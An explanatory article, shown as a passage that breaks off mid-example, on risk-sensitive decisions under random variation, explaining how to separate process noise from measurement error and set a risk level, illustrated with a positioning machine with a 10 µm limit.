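# Risk-sensitive decisions under random variation: separating process noise from measurement error and setting the risk level

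## Outcomes, readings and risk levels: the basic ideas

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how to choose when the same choice can lead to different results. Decision theorists, statisticians and control engineers all work on it, with problems that range from setting the speed of a machine tool to operating the gates of a reservoir. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of the control literature, Wang and Chapman (2021) adopt the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025), George Dantzig and Abraham Charnes pioneered optimisation under uncertainty in the 1950s.

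In practice, results usually vary from run to run, and the instruments that record them are imperfect, so some of the recorded variation is measurement error. Someone who wants to run a machine close to its limit needs to know how much of the variation is real and must decide how often exceeding the limit is tolerable.

### The decision and its metrics

A decision here is a choice of settings that someone can repeat, such as the gains of a controller or the speed of a conveyor. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form for controller tuning. The engineer picks the settings, runs the system once, records what it does and computes a single number, the cost of that run. In the paper's worked example, a cart balances a pole while following jumps in its target position for 30 seconds, and the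 cost combines tracking error with control effort. The engineer only needs to change a setting and observe the effect, without knowing the equations of the cart or even the formula inside the controller.

A number of this kind is either a performance metric or a constraint metric. A performance metric is a quantity that the decision-maker wants to optimize, such as cycle time or cost. A constraint metric must stay within a limit, and pushing it further inside the limit has no benefit in itself. Wang and Chapman give the example of a reservoir's water level, which must stay below the height at which the reservoir overflows.

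The same quantity can be the performance metric in one problem and the constraint metric in another. In *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, König, Ozols and colleagues (2023) tuned one axis of a high-precision positioning system of the sort that semiconductor manufacturers use. They treated tracking error as the performance metric and a vibration measure as the constraint metric, and they set the vibration limit after a small number of earlier experiments. A factory that works to a fixed tolerance would more naturally make tracking error the constraint and try to save time.

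### Outcome and reading

Write Z for the outcome, the value that a metric actually took on a particular run, and Y for the reading, the value that the instrument gave. Then

Y = Z + E

where E is the measurement error, the difference between the reading and the outcome that actually occurred. This agrees with the entry on the term in the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM's *measurement error* (the initials stand for the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology) defines it as the measured value minus a reference value. A draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), words the definition more generally but still in terms of reference values. Whether anyone knows the size of E depends on the reference. Put a certified 50 kg weight on a scale and the error is plain. Put a person on it and the error is unknown, because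 nobody knows the person's true weight at that moment.

Suppose that a person's true weight on five mornings is 75.9, 76.5, 76.0, 75.7 and 75.9 kg. The mean (average) is 76.0 kg. The differences from the mean are −0.1, 0.5, 0, −0.3 and −0.1 kg, and their squares add up to 0.36 kg². Dividing this sum by four, one less than the number of mornings, gives the variance, 0.09 kg². The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, 0.3 kg, which is in the same units as the weights and is roughly the size of a typical difference from the mean.

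A quantile is the level that a given share of outcomes stay at or below, so 95% of outcomes are at or below the 95% quantile. If the weights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. For a mean of 76.0 kg and a standard deviation of 0.3 kg, that is about 76.5 kg, and the person weighs more than this on roughly one morning in twenty.

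The same arithmetic applies to readings, with one complication. When the error bears no relation to the outcome, the variances add:

variance of Y = variance of Z + variance of E

To see why, let z be the outcome's deviation from its mean and e the error's deviation from its mean. The reading then deviates from its mean by z + e, whose square is z² + 2ze + e². If the error does not tend to rise or fall with the outcome, the middle term averages to zero, leaving the sum of the two variances. Standard deviations do not add in this way. The rule fails when the error does tend to rise or fall with the outcome, as with a scale that reads 3% low at every load.

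### Chance, ignorance and instrument error

Aleatoric uncertainty, or process noise, is real variation in the outcome when someone repeats the same decision. For example, a person's weight varies from one morning to the next even when they eat the same amount each day, and a better scale would not remove this variation. Heymsfield, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing energy requirements for body weight maintenance*, kept six adults on a research ward, held their energy intake constant for ten days and weighed them each day before breakfast. The standard deviation of a person's weight averaged 0.29 kg. The variation is probably larger in ordinary life, because the study included only people whose weight stayed within 1 kg.

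Scales add variation of their own. Yorkin, Spaccarotella and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and consistency of weights provided by home bathroom scales*, tested 61 scales that volunteers brought in, loading each twice with the same certified weights. The two readings differed by about 0.11 kg for every 45 kg of load. Because the weights had not changed, the difference was entirely measurement error.

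Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge about something fixed, such as the person's long-run average weight, and more data can reduce it. If the day-to-day standard deviation is 0.3 kg, a single weighing typically misses that average by about 0.3 kg. Averaging weighings from ten unrelated mornings reduces the typical error to 0.3/√10, or about 0.1 kg, while the day-to-day variation stays at 0.3 kg.

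Yorkin and colleagues also found that, before adjustment, empty dial scales were off zero by an average of 0.95 kg, and one read 7.9 kg. This offset is a measurement error, but it is the same at every weighing, so it adds nothing to the spread of the readings. The owner's uncertainty about its size is epistemic. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it bears on what is unknown. A hundred more weighings on the same scale would not help, because each contains the same offset, but one look at the empty scale would show its size.

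A fixed but unknown quantity has no aleatoric uncertainty. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) makes this point about satellites that are due to pass close to each other. Operators infer the orbits from radar, optical and GPS data, all of which contain errors. Fresh data would change the estimates but not the satellites' paths, so the computed probability of a collision describes the operator's state of knowledge. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking data lowers that probability, even though the paths stay the same.

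Not everyone thinks the distinction requires two kinds of probability. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that a probability always expresses a rational degree of belief, whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. The paper traces "aleatory" to *alea*, Latin for a dice game, and "epistemic" to *episteme*, Greek for knowledge. The disagreement matters less for practical decisions than it may seem, because both sides can accept that further study reduces uncertainty about a fixed quantity but does not stop a varying quantity from varying.

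The boundary between epistemic and aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty is harder to settle. Maher, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *Weekly, Seasonal, and Festive Period Weight Gain Among Australian Adults*, tracked the weights of 368 people for a year and found that weight varied by about 0.3% within each week, or some 250 g for the average participant. It peaked on Mondays and Tuesdays and was lowest on Fridays. This variation looks like noise until the day of the week is taken into account, which makes part of it predictable. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a finer model, and aleatory if not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining.

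Once the decision is specified, the label "process noise" is not arbitrary. If the temperature of a workshop affects a machine, and the operator neither controls the temperature nor knows it before choosing a setting, its effect counts as process noise. If the operator has a thermometer and can adjust the setting to the temperature, some of that noise becomes predictable.

The machine-learning literature uses these words differently. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (2024), for instance, counts measurement error as aleatoric. This is reasonable for its problem, recovering a hidden signal from one noisy measurement, because better modelling cannot remove the noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that the field has given the two terms several meanings at once. Merging process noise with measurement error is unhelpful for someone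 who has to respect a limit, because only Z, not E, can put a part out of tolerance. Laboratory medicine has long had separate names for the two. Clinicians call them biological variation in the patient and analytical variation in the test, as *What's in a number* explains.

### A positioning machine with a 10 µm limit

Suppose a machine that moves a part has three speed settings. The performance metric is the cycle time, the number of seconds one move takes. The constraint metric is the peak error, the furthest the part strays from its intended path during the move, which must not exceed 10 micrometres (µm). The figures below are invented, but their scale is realistic because the axis that König and colleagues tuned has a positioning accuracy of 10 µm or better.

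| Setting | Cycle time | Mean peak error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 s | 9.0 µm | 1.0 µm |
| Medium | 1.00 s | 8.0 µm | 2.0 µm |
| Slow | 1.10 s | 7.0 µm | 3.0 µm |

The margin is the distance between the average outcome and the limit. The word "error" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Peak error is an outcome, Z, because the machine produces it, while measurement error, E, comes from the gauge. The JCGM vocabulary has a note against confusing measurement error with production error.

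At every setting the peak error varies from move to move with a standard deviation of 1.2 µm. The gauge has no offset, but its random error has a standard deviation of 0.9 µm. The variances add up to 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25, so readings from many repeats of one setting will have a standard deviation of 1.5 µm. Equal spread at all three settings is a simplification. On real machines the noise is often heteroscedastic, meaning that its variance depends on the decision. König and colleagues found this on their axis, where the variance changed mostly with one of the controller gains.

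### Three attitudes to risk

Knowing the spread does not tell the operator what to do about it. Wang and Chapman sort the possible attitudes into three groups.

A risk-neutral decision-maker looks only at the average. In Stenger and colleagues, the standard tuning problem is to find the settings with the lowest expected cost, treating the variation between runs as noise around it. This approach makes sense where good and bad runs cancel out over time, as with electricity bills. Wang and Chapman criticize it for ignoring everything about the distribution of costs except the mean. All three settings of the positioning machine have a mean peak error below 10 µm, so an operator who also judged the limit by the mean would see no difference between them except speed.

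At the other extreme, the worst-case attitude plans for the most harmful outcome that the circumstances allow. It has a strong record in aerospace. Wang and Chapman think it suitable when engineers know the bounds on the disturbances with enough certainty, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting plan is not too cautious to use. The positioning machine does not meet the first condition, because its variation follows a bell curve, which has no largest value. No setting passes until somebody chooses a bound, and which settings pass then depends on that bound.

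The risk-averse attitude lies between them. It takes account of the unfavourable part of the distribution without basing the decision only on the worst conceivable case. There are many ways to do this, from penalising variance to averaging over the worst cases, and formal risk measures make them exact. Each has a risk parameter, a number that sets how strongly the decision-maker avoids bad outcomes. For a limit, the usual parameter is the risk level ε, the largest probability of violation that the decision-maker accepts. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* notes that a design that may ignore the most extreme cases can perform better than one that must withstand them all.

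The operator of the positioning machine uses a risk level of 5%, meaning that the 95% quantile of the peak error must be no higher than 10 µm.

One open question is how much of the spread is real variation rather than measurement error. The example gives the two components, 1.2 and 0.9, but an operator on a shop floor would see only the combined 1.5 and would need further measurements to separate them. Another question is which setting is acceptable. Running without a pause, the machine makes about 3,790 moves an hour on fast, 3,600 on medium and 3,270 on slow, so the operator loses output by choosing a slower setting than is needed to avoid ruining parts.

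Someone has to choose the 5% risk level, because measuring the machine does not determine it. At the medium setting, a 5% level would allow up to 180 moves an hour outside the limit. That may be fine if a later inspection catches the bad parts cheaply, but intolerable if it does not. Satellite operators use far smaller risk levels, which measurements of the satellites do not determine either. According to Balch and colleagues, a group at NASA's Goddard centre treats an encounter as high risk once the computed probability of collision exceeds 0.00044, about 1 in 2,300.

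## How real variation is separated from measurement error

The operator of the positioning machine sees readings with a standard deviation of 1.5 µm and needs to know how much of that spread comes from the machine.

### Why one reading per run is not enough

Suppose the operator runs the medium setting many times and takes one reading of the peak error on each run. The readings form a bell curve with a mean of 8.0 µm and a variance of 2.25 µm². A machine with a variance of 1.44 and a gauge with a variance of 0.81 would produce this curve. So would a machine with a variance of 2.00 and a gauge with 0.25, or a machine with 2.25 and a perfect gauge. Independent bell curves add up to another bell curve, and their variances add too. The total is 2.25 in all three cases, so even a million readings would fit them equally well.

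Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of observations. Here the total variance is identifiable, but its split between real variation and measurement error is not. Collecting more data of the same kind would improve an imprecise estimate, but it would not identify the split.

Separating real variation from measurement error takes extra information. In *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, Jiang and Yang (2026) say this information can come from repeated readings, calibration or a stated error structure. They also warn that the separation works only for the population of runs, so an operator who knows that the gauge's variance is 0.81 still does not know the error in a particular reading.

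### Repeated readings of the same run

If an outcome does not change between readings, any difference between the readings is measurement error. Suppose each move of the machine scribes a line on a test plate, and the operator can measure the line's largest deviation repeatedly. The operator makes 30 moves and reads each line four times. This is a nested design because each reading belongs to a single move, and its variance components are the variances of the process noise and the measurement error.

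Within a run the outcome is the same for all four readings, so their variance estimates the gauge's variance, 0.81. The average of the four readings contains the outcome plus the average of four errors. Averaging four unrelated errors divides their variance by four, so

variance of run means = 1.44 + 0.81/4 = 1.6425

The operator subtracts 0.81/4 from the variance of the run means, 1.6425, to get a process variance of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 1.2 µm. The variance of the run means overstates the process variance because some gauge error remains after averaging.

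A very large study would give these exact figures, but estimates from 30 runs scatter around them. The gauge's variance is easier to estimate because each run provides three independent comparisons between its four readings, or 90 in all. If the errors follow a bell curve, the exact 95% interval that Jiang and Yang give for it runs from about 0.62 to 1.11. The estimate of the process variance rests on only 30 run means. Its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is about 0.43, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 2.77. In standard deviations that is 0.9 to 1.7 µm, a wide range for someone with a 10 µm limit.

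Better readings would help little, because even with a perfect gauge, the standard error from the same 30 moves would still be 0.38. More runs help much more, as the table shows for a fixed total of 120 readings.

| How the operator spends 120 readings | Standard error of the process variance (true value 1.44) |
|---|---|
| 15 runs, 8 readings each | 0.58 |
| 30 runs, 4 readings each | 0.43 |
| 60 runs, 2 readings each | 0.35 |
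| 120 runs, 1 reading each, gauge variance already known | 0.29 |

Two readings per run are enough when runs are cheap, but extra readings are worth more when each run ruins an expensive part. The same trade-off applies to an optimiser that repeats trials at each setting.

The subtraction can also give a negative number. If the machine were very steady, with a process variance of 0.04, about three in ten studies with 30 runs and four readings per run would produce a negative estimate. Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. Jiang and Yang point out that this changes the statistical procedure and that the analyst should report the replacement.

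Factories use a fuller version of the design called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, in which several people each measure the same parts several times. In the standard model, which Jiang and Yang describe, a reading is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the part, an effect of the person, an interaction between the two, and a leftover error. Repeatability is the variance of the leftover error, the spread when one person measures the same part again. Reproducibility is the variance of the person effect plus that of the interaction, the extra spread when somebody else does the measuring. Repeatability and reproducibility add up to the gauge's variance, while the variance of the part effect is real variation between parts.

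The fuller study catches errors that one person's repeats would miss, such as always pressing the gauge too hard. The operator's 30 lines have the same weakness. If the operator clamps each plate once and then takes four readings, all four share any clamping error. With a clamping variance of 0.30, the calculation would count that error as process variation and give a process variance of 1.74. Unclamping the plate between readings makes the clamping error count as measurement error instead.

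Taking more readings does not remove a constant bias in the gauge, like the offset of a bathroom scale. If the gauge always read 0.5 µm low, both variance estimates would still be correct, but the medium setting would appear to have a margin of 2.5 µm when its true margin was 2.0 µm.

### Calibration against a standard

To find a gauge's bias, the operator needs an object whose true value is known. Suppose the operator takes 200 readings of a reference line that a standards laboratory has certified as deviating by 8.00 µm. If the readings average 8.30 µm, the gauge reads 0.30 µm high, and the operator can subtract 0.30 µm from every later reading. The spread of the 200 readings comes only from measurement error, so it also estimates the gauge's variance to within about 10%. The operator can then read each production run once and subtract the gauge's variance from the variance of those readings,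 which gives a process variance of 2.25 − 0.81 = 1.44 µm².

The subtraction is reliable only if the gauge is precise, because otherwise a small error in the gauge's assumed standard deviation can change the result substantially. In an illustration by Jiang and Yang, a recorded characteristic has a standard deviation of 0.120 and the gauge's standard deviation lies between 0.030 and 0.050. Subtracting the variances leaves a process standard deviation between 0.109 and 0.116, so the uncertainty about the gauge hardly matters. On the positioning machine, if the operator knows only that the gauge's standard deviation lies between 0.7 and 1.1 µm, the process standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.33 µm.

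Calibration assumes that the gauge's errors on the standard are like its errors on the real object. But a polished reference line may be easier to read than a line from a production run, and the error may grow with the size of the quantity, as it did on the bathroom scales that Yorkin and colleagues tested. Jiang and Yang allow a variance from a gauge study to be used as the error variance in production data only if the scale, the period and the included sources of error match.

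Instruments also drift. If the workshop warms up in the afternoon, both the machine and the gauge may expand, and the readings will rise. Jiang and Yang note that separate variances for machine and gauge cannot then show which of them moved. Measuring the reference line again at three o'clock would show how much of the rise came from the gauge.

### Two instruments at once

Repeated readings need an outcome that stays available, and many outcomes last only a moment. Two instruments that record the same event get round this. Let a laser gauge give Y1 = Z + E1 and a camera give Y2 = Z + E2, with errors that are unrelated to the outcome and to each other. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Writing the deviations in small letters, the product is

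(z + e1)(z + e2) = z² + z·e2 + z·e1 + e1·e2

and the last three terms average to zero. The covariance of the two readings is therefore the variance of the outcome. If the camera's error variance is 1.00, the laser readings have a variance of 2.25, the camera readings 2.44 and the covariance is 1.44. Subtracting 1.44 from each of the other two figures gives the error variance of each instrument. Sixty runs recorded by both instruments give a standard error of about 0.36 for the process variance, much the same as reading 60 lines twice with the laser.

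The method assumes that the two instruments' errors are uncorrelated. If both instruments stand on one vibrating frame, the vibration enters both readings, so the covariance includes it as if it were process noise. Scale errors also carry over to the covariance, so if the camera reads every deviation 3% low, the covariance is 3% low.

The operator needs more than a variance, because the rule that the 95% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean assumes a bell curve, and a real machine may have rare large errors that a bell curve would understate. Kotlarski showed in 1967 that the whole distribution of the outcome can be recovered from the readings of two instruments. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (Franguridi and Moon, 2025) states the result for this arrangement. The outcome and the two errors must be jointly independent, one of the errors must average zero, and their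 characteristic functions must never equal zero.

The characteristic function of a quantity X, written φ_X(t), is the average of e^(itX), where i is the square root of −1. It determines the whole distribution of X, and for a sum of independent quantities it is the product of their separate functions. The joint characteristic function of the two readings is therefore

φ(s, t) = average of e^(i(s·Y1 + t·Y2)) = φ_Z(s + t) · φ_E1(s) · φ_E2(t)

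We take the logarithm of the joint characteristic function of the two readings, differentiate with respect to s and set s to zero. The camera's error drops out because its term does not contain s. The laser's error contributes only i times its mean, which is zero by assumption. This leaves the slope of log φ_Z at t. Integrating the slope from zero to t gives log φ_Z(t), and exponentiating gives φ_Z(t). Dividing the characteristic function of the laser readings by φ_Z gives the characteristic function of the laser's error. This determines the error's distribution, so we do not have to assume its shape.

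The assumption that one error averages zero replaces the earlier calibration. Without it, adding 0.5 µm to every outcome and subtracting 0.5 µm from every error would leave every reading unchanged, so the lemma still needs one instrument that is known to have no bias.

Franguridi and Moon note that the condition on zeros rules out every error with a limited range, including common ones such as the rounding error of a digital display. A later extension by Evdokimov and White uses a weaker condition that rounding error meets.

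Luo (2026), in *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics*, gives a more visual argument. Suppose neither instrument can be wrong by more than 2 µm. If the two readings of one run differ by almost 4 µm, the lower must be about 2 µm too low and the higher about 2 µm too high, so the true value is about 2 µm below the higher reading. The outcome can therefore be read almost exactly from runs with very large disagreements. Because the errors are independent of the outcome, outcomes in these runs have the same distribution as in all runs. Luo extends the argument to unbounded errors, provided that large errors are sufficiently rarer than under a bell curve. It fails for bell-curve errors because the average of the two errors is just as uncertain after a large disagreement as after a small one. Luo uses the extreme runs only to prove that the answer is unique, and expects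 an actual estimate to use all the data.

A distribution can be identifiable and still hard to estimate. According to *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020), the quantiles of the hidden quantity in Kotlarski's setting can be "irregularly identified" even when the error distributions are known, which means that estimates of them improve more slowly with extra data than an ordinary average does. A limit with a 5% risk level depends on a quantile, so an operator should expect to need many more runs to estimate it than to estimate the variance. *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity* (2018) gives a way to draw confidence bands around the estimated density to show how uncertain it is.

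### Separation over time

A single instrument can be enough to separate real variation from measurement error if disturbances to the process persist. A warm bearing, for example, affects the machine's next few moves as well, whereas a random error in one reading has no effect on the next.

Suppose that 80% of the machine's deviation from its mean carries over from one move to the next, with fresh disturbances keeping the process variance at 1.44. Readings one move apart then have a covariance of 0.8 × 1.44 = 1.152, and readings two moves apart have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.44 = 0.922. The gauge's errors add nothing to these covariances because they are unrelated to each other. The operator divides 0.922 by 1.152 to recover the 80%, then divides 1.152 by 0.8 to recover the process variance of 1.44. The remaining 0.81 of the total variance comes from the gauge's errors.

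Separating real variation from measurement error requires readings two moves apart. Capitán, Megías and Sardón (2026) proved in *Cotangent-Lift Inference of Stochastic Microbial Dynamics* that pairs of consecutive readings are not enough, because a slow process with much measurement error can produce the same pairs as a faster process with less error. The table applies their result to the machine.

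| Carried over to the next move | Process variance | Error variance | Total variance | Covariance, one move apart | Covariance, two moves apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.44 | 0.81 | 2.25 | 1.152 | 0.922 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 0.33 | 2.25 | 1.152 | 0.691 |
| 51% | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.152 | 0.590 |

Only the last column distinguishes the three machines. Analysts very commonly fit such data by comparing each reading with the one before it, a method that never uses that column.

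Capitán and colleagues study gut bacteria, which laboratories sample roughly daily, with DNA extraction and sequencing adding error to each sample. Ecologists often estimate how quickly a species returns to its usual level by regressing each change in abundance on the current abundance, as though the measurements were exact. In simulations with a true recovery time of 30 hours, this regression gave 43.7 hours with no measurement error, 35.0 hours with a moderate amount and 27.9 hours with twice as much. The long gaps between samples lengthen the estimate, and measurement error shortens it. At some level of error the two biases cancel, but an analyst could not tell this from the regression.

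Their alternative treats the true abundance as hidden and fits the whole record at once. It uses a filter, which keeps a running estimate of the hidden value, predicts the next reading from it, and corrects the estimate when the reading arrives. In a published series of gut samples, the method detected significant measurement error in six of twelve bacterial groups. For the dominant group in one person, it estimated a recovery time of 64 hours, compared with 19 from the older method. The standard error was 34 hours, so the two estimates are only about 1.3 standard errors apart.

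Time structure cannot separate process noise from measurement error when each move's deviation is unrelated to the last, because the covariances between moves are then zero for both. A drifting instrument causes the opposite problem: its error persists from one move to the next, so it is mistaken for process noise. The measurement errors must also not affect the process. If a controller acts on the readings, sensor noise feeds back into the machine's motion, and part of it becomes real variation.

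Separating process noise from measurement error is harder when the process noise is heteroscedastic, meaning that its size changes with the state of the system. In *Learning stochasticity*, Pillonetto, Giaretta and Bisiacco (2025) consider a system whose next state depends on an unknown average tendency and an unknown noise level, both of which vary with the current state. The analyst has only noisy readings, and infinitely many combinations of tendency and noise level can explain them equally well. The paper's method, Trine, selects a smooth solution from among these combinations. It first fits a smooth curve for the tendency and records whether each residual is positive or negative. It then uses those signs to reconstruct the individual random shocks, and finally smooths the size of the shocks to estimate the noise level at each state.

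They tested Trine on simulated systems, where the right answer is known. These included a model of fish stocks, in which the noise grows with the population, and a model of a nerve cell, sampled at 2,000 points, in which the noise depends on the cell's voltage. Trine recovered the noise levels closely. Over several benchmarks it performed about as well as a method given the true shocks, which no real experimenter has. In these tests the measurement error was about a third as large as the process noise. On the positioning machine it is three quarters as large, so the problem there would be harder.

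*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos, 2025) addresses the related question of how to pick the simplest adequate equation for a random system from a large library of candidates. Measurement error can lead to the wrong choice, so the thesis develops a variant of its selection rule designed to withstand such error.

### One-off and destructive measurements

Some outcomes can be measured only once. A tensile test pulls a metal bar until it breaks, so the test cannot be repeated on the same bar. If the positioning machine did not scribe a line, each move could also be measured only once.

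The usual substitute for repeated measurements is to measure similar objects and treat them as repeats. An engineer cuts two specimens from the same bar, breaks both and attributes the difference between them to the testing machine. This assumes that the specimens are identical. Suppose the true variance in strength is 1.44, of which 0.20 is variation within a single bar, and the testing machine's error variance is 0.81. The engineer would then estimate an error variance of 1.01 and a process variance of only 1.24. This bias is dangerous because it counts real variation as measurement error.

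Although the bar cannot be pulled again, the engineer may still be able to estimate the measurement error by calibrating the force sensor with known weights or by recording the same break with two sensors. Without either, the engineer can conclude from the readings only that the process variance lies between zero and the variance of the readings, and any narrower range requires an assumption.

Two recent methods each assume that one source of variation is absent. Salimi, Warne and Drovandi (2026), in *Bayesian inference for ordinary differential equations models with heteroscedastic measurement error*, fit deterministic equations and treat all the remaining spread as measurement error, whose size can change over time. This is sensible if the system is close to deterministic, but otherwise it counts real variation as measurement error. Salimi and colleagues themselves list mistaking a random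 system for a deterministic one among the causes of residuals whose variance changes with the state. The regression for gut bacteria made the opposite assumption, that the instrument had no error.

Potter, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*, estimate how noise varies across settings when no setting occurs twice. They assume that the average and the noise level both change smoothly, so nearby settings can serve as rough repeats. Their procedure fits the average, smooths the squared residuals to estimate the noise level, and repeats both steps. They caution that the residuals also include errors in the fitted average. Even with a perfect fit, the estimated variance at each setting combines process variation and measurement error, and separating them requires one of the methods above.

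### Does the line depend on the model?

All these methods rely on the idea of repeating the same run. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, reports that most of the literature ties aleatoric uncertainty to repeating the same experiment many times. Critics reply that no two runs are identical, so someone has to choose which differences to ignore.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's 2009 definition already made the label depend on the modeller. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". *JUCAL* (2026) explains that measuring an additional feature of each sample can move the line by reducing aleatoric uncertainty, as the workshop thermometer did. *Position* (2025) adds that researchers disagree even about what "irreducible" means.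 Some count whatever the chosen type of model cannot explain as irreducible, while others object that a better type of model might explain it.

Suppose variation between moves within a day accounts for 1.00 of the positioning machine's variance of 1.44, and differences between days account for the other 0.44. An operator who makes all 30 test moves on a Tuesday will get an estimate near 1.00, however good the gauge is. The Tuesday average will also be off by that day's shift, typically about 0.7 µm, and more moves on Tuesday would not remove this error. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) describes a similar limit in scientific experiments. Theories rarely specify every condition of an experiment, and when a series of repeats shares an unrecorded condition, adding repeats to that series cannot average out its effect.

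Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, take a firmer position. They treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer, who looks with "imperfect glasses at a random reality". Their example is a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If those figures are exact, the probability of failure is about 0.27%. If the standard deviation of the strength is really 12, their formula gives about 0.89%. An engineer who does not know which standard deviation is right is also uncertain about the probability of failure, and Li and colleagues want to keep that uncertainty separate from the random variation in strength and load.

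The critics are right that "variation when somebody repeats the decision" has no meaning until somebody says what repeating involves, but the decision usually settles that. An operator who checks a trial part every morning and resets the machine removes most of the difference between days, and can plan with a variance near 1.00. An operator who sets the machine once and leaves it for a year must plan with 1.44. Neither can simply choose the more convenient number, because the actual routine determines how much the parts vary. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* supports this approach by proposing to derive measures of uncertainty from a decision and its losses.

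Whether an uncertainty is labeled real variation or measurement error does not matter if the decision is the same either way. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States set out to test whether the conclusions of a safety analysis hold when analysts reclassify its uncertainties, and it cites the view that ambiguity is unimportant if it does not affect the conclusions. Separating real variation from measurement error also takes effort. *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), a critique of one method for estimating earthquake hazard, observes that much if not most of the effort would go into handling uncertainty.

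The distinction between an outcome and its measurement is firmer than the distinction between chance and ignorance. Whether a part fits depends on the path the machine actually took, regardless of the model chosen, but what the operator can learn about that path depends on where the data comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only data from a different source can remove, such as ignorance of a gauge's constant offset.

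Using the decision to separate real variation from measurement error works least well when future runs will differ from the test runs in ways nobody has sampled. If the factory has no heating and the operator tests in March, the decision should account for winter variation, but the data don't include it. The operator can spread the test runs over more days, material batches and temperatures, or widen the estimate by judgement, but can't calculate the missing variation from the March readings.

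## What goes wrong when the two are confused

The operator of the positioning machine can attribute all of the spread in the readings to the gauge or all of it to the machine, and each mistake leads to a different wrong speed.

### Three answers from the same readings

Suppose the operator takes 100 readings at each setting. The readings average 9.0 µm on fast, 8.0 µm on medium and 7.0 µm on slow, with a standard deviation of 1.5 µm at each setting. The limit is 10 µm and the risk level is 5%.

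An operator who attributes all the variation in the readings to the gauge believes that each setting has one true peak error. The mean of 100 readings has a standard error of 1.5/√100 = 0.15 µm, so at the fast setting the limit is more than six standard errors above the mean, and the chance that the true value exceeds it appears to be less than one in a billion. All three settings pass this test, so the operator picks the fastest.

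In fact the peak error varies between moves with a standard deviation of 1.2 µm, which repeated readings of the same lines would reveal. On the fast setting, the limit is 1.0/1.2 = 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, and 20.2% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The machine therefore breaks the limit about 770 times an hour, and taking more readings would only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

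An operator who attributes all the measured variation to the machine uses 1.5 µm as the process standard deviation. Medium speed then seems to break the limit on 9.1% of moves, and only slow speed, at 2.3%, seems acceptable. This mistake ruins no parts, but the machine makes about 330 fewer moves an hour than it could at medium speed, a loss of 9%.

| Setting | All spread blamed on the gauge | All spread blamed on the machine | Separated (true rate) |
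|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | passes | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| Medium | passes | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Slow | passes | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Operator's choice | fast | slow | medium |

The operator who separates the two sources finds that the medium setting breaks the limit on 4.8% of moves, just inside the 5% level. That level requires a margin of 1.645 × 1.2 = 1.97 µm, and medium has 2.00 µm, so it would fail if the process standard deviation were 1.22 µm instead of 1.20 µm. A study of 30 runs only places the standard deviation between about 0.9 and 1.7 µm, which is too wide a range to settle the choice. Being confident of it would take thousands of runs, and slow may be the sensible setting until then.

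Factories often make the same comparison with a capability index, which for a single upper limit is the margin divided by three standard deviations. Jiang and Yang show that random gauge error lowers an index computed from readings by a factor of √(1 + τ²), where τ is the gauge's standard deviation divided by the machine's. Here τ is 0.75, so the factor is 1.25 and the index for medium falls from 0.56 to 0.44.

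Jiang and Yang also describe Villeta and colleagues' rule for deciding whether to spend money on the gauge or on the process. The rule treats the gauge as adequate if the apparent index is between 58% and 91% of the real one. The operator's gauge, at 80%, would pass. It is good enough for choosing the right speed, as long as the operator subtracts the gauge's variance.

### Judging a single move

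Suppose the machine is running on medium, the gauge shows 10.5 µm for one move, and the operator wants to know whether that move broke the limit. The operator doesn't know the gauge's error on this reading, but does know how the machine usually behaves.

The reading is 2.5 µm above the setting's mean of 8.0 µm. Some of that excess probably came from the machine and some from the gauge, and on average the machine's share is its share of the total variance, 1.44/2.25 = 64%. The best estimate of the true peak error is therefore

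8.0 + 0.64 × 2.5 = 9.6 µm

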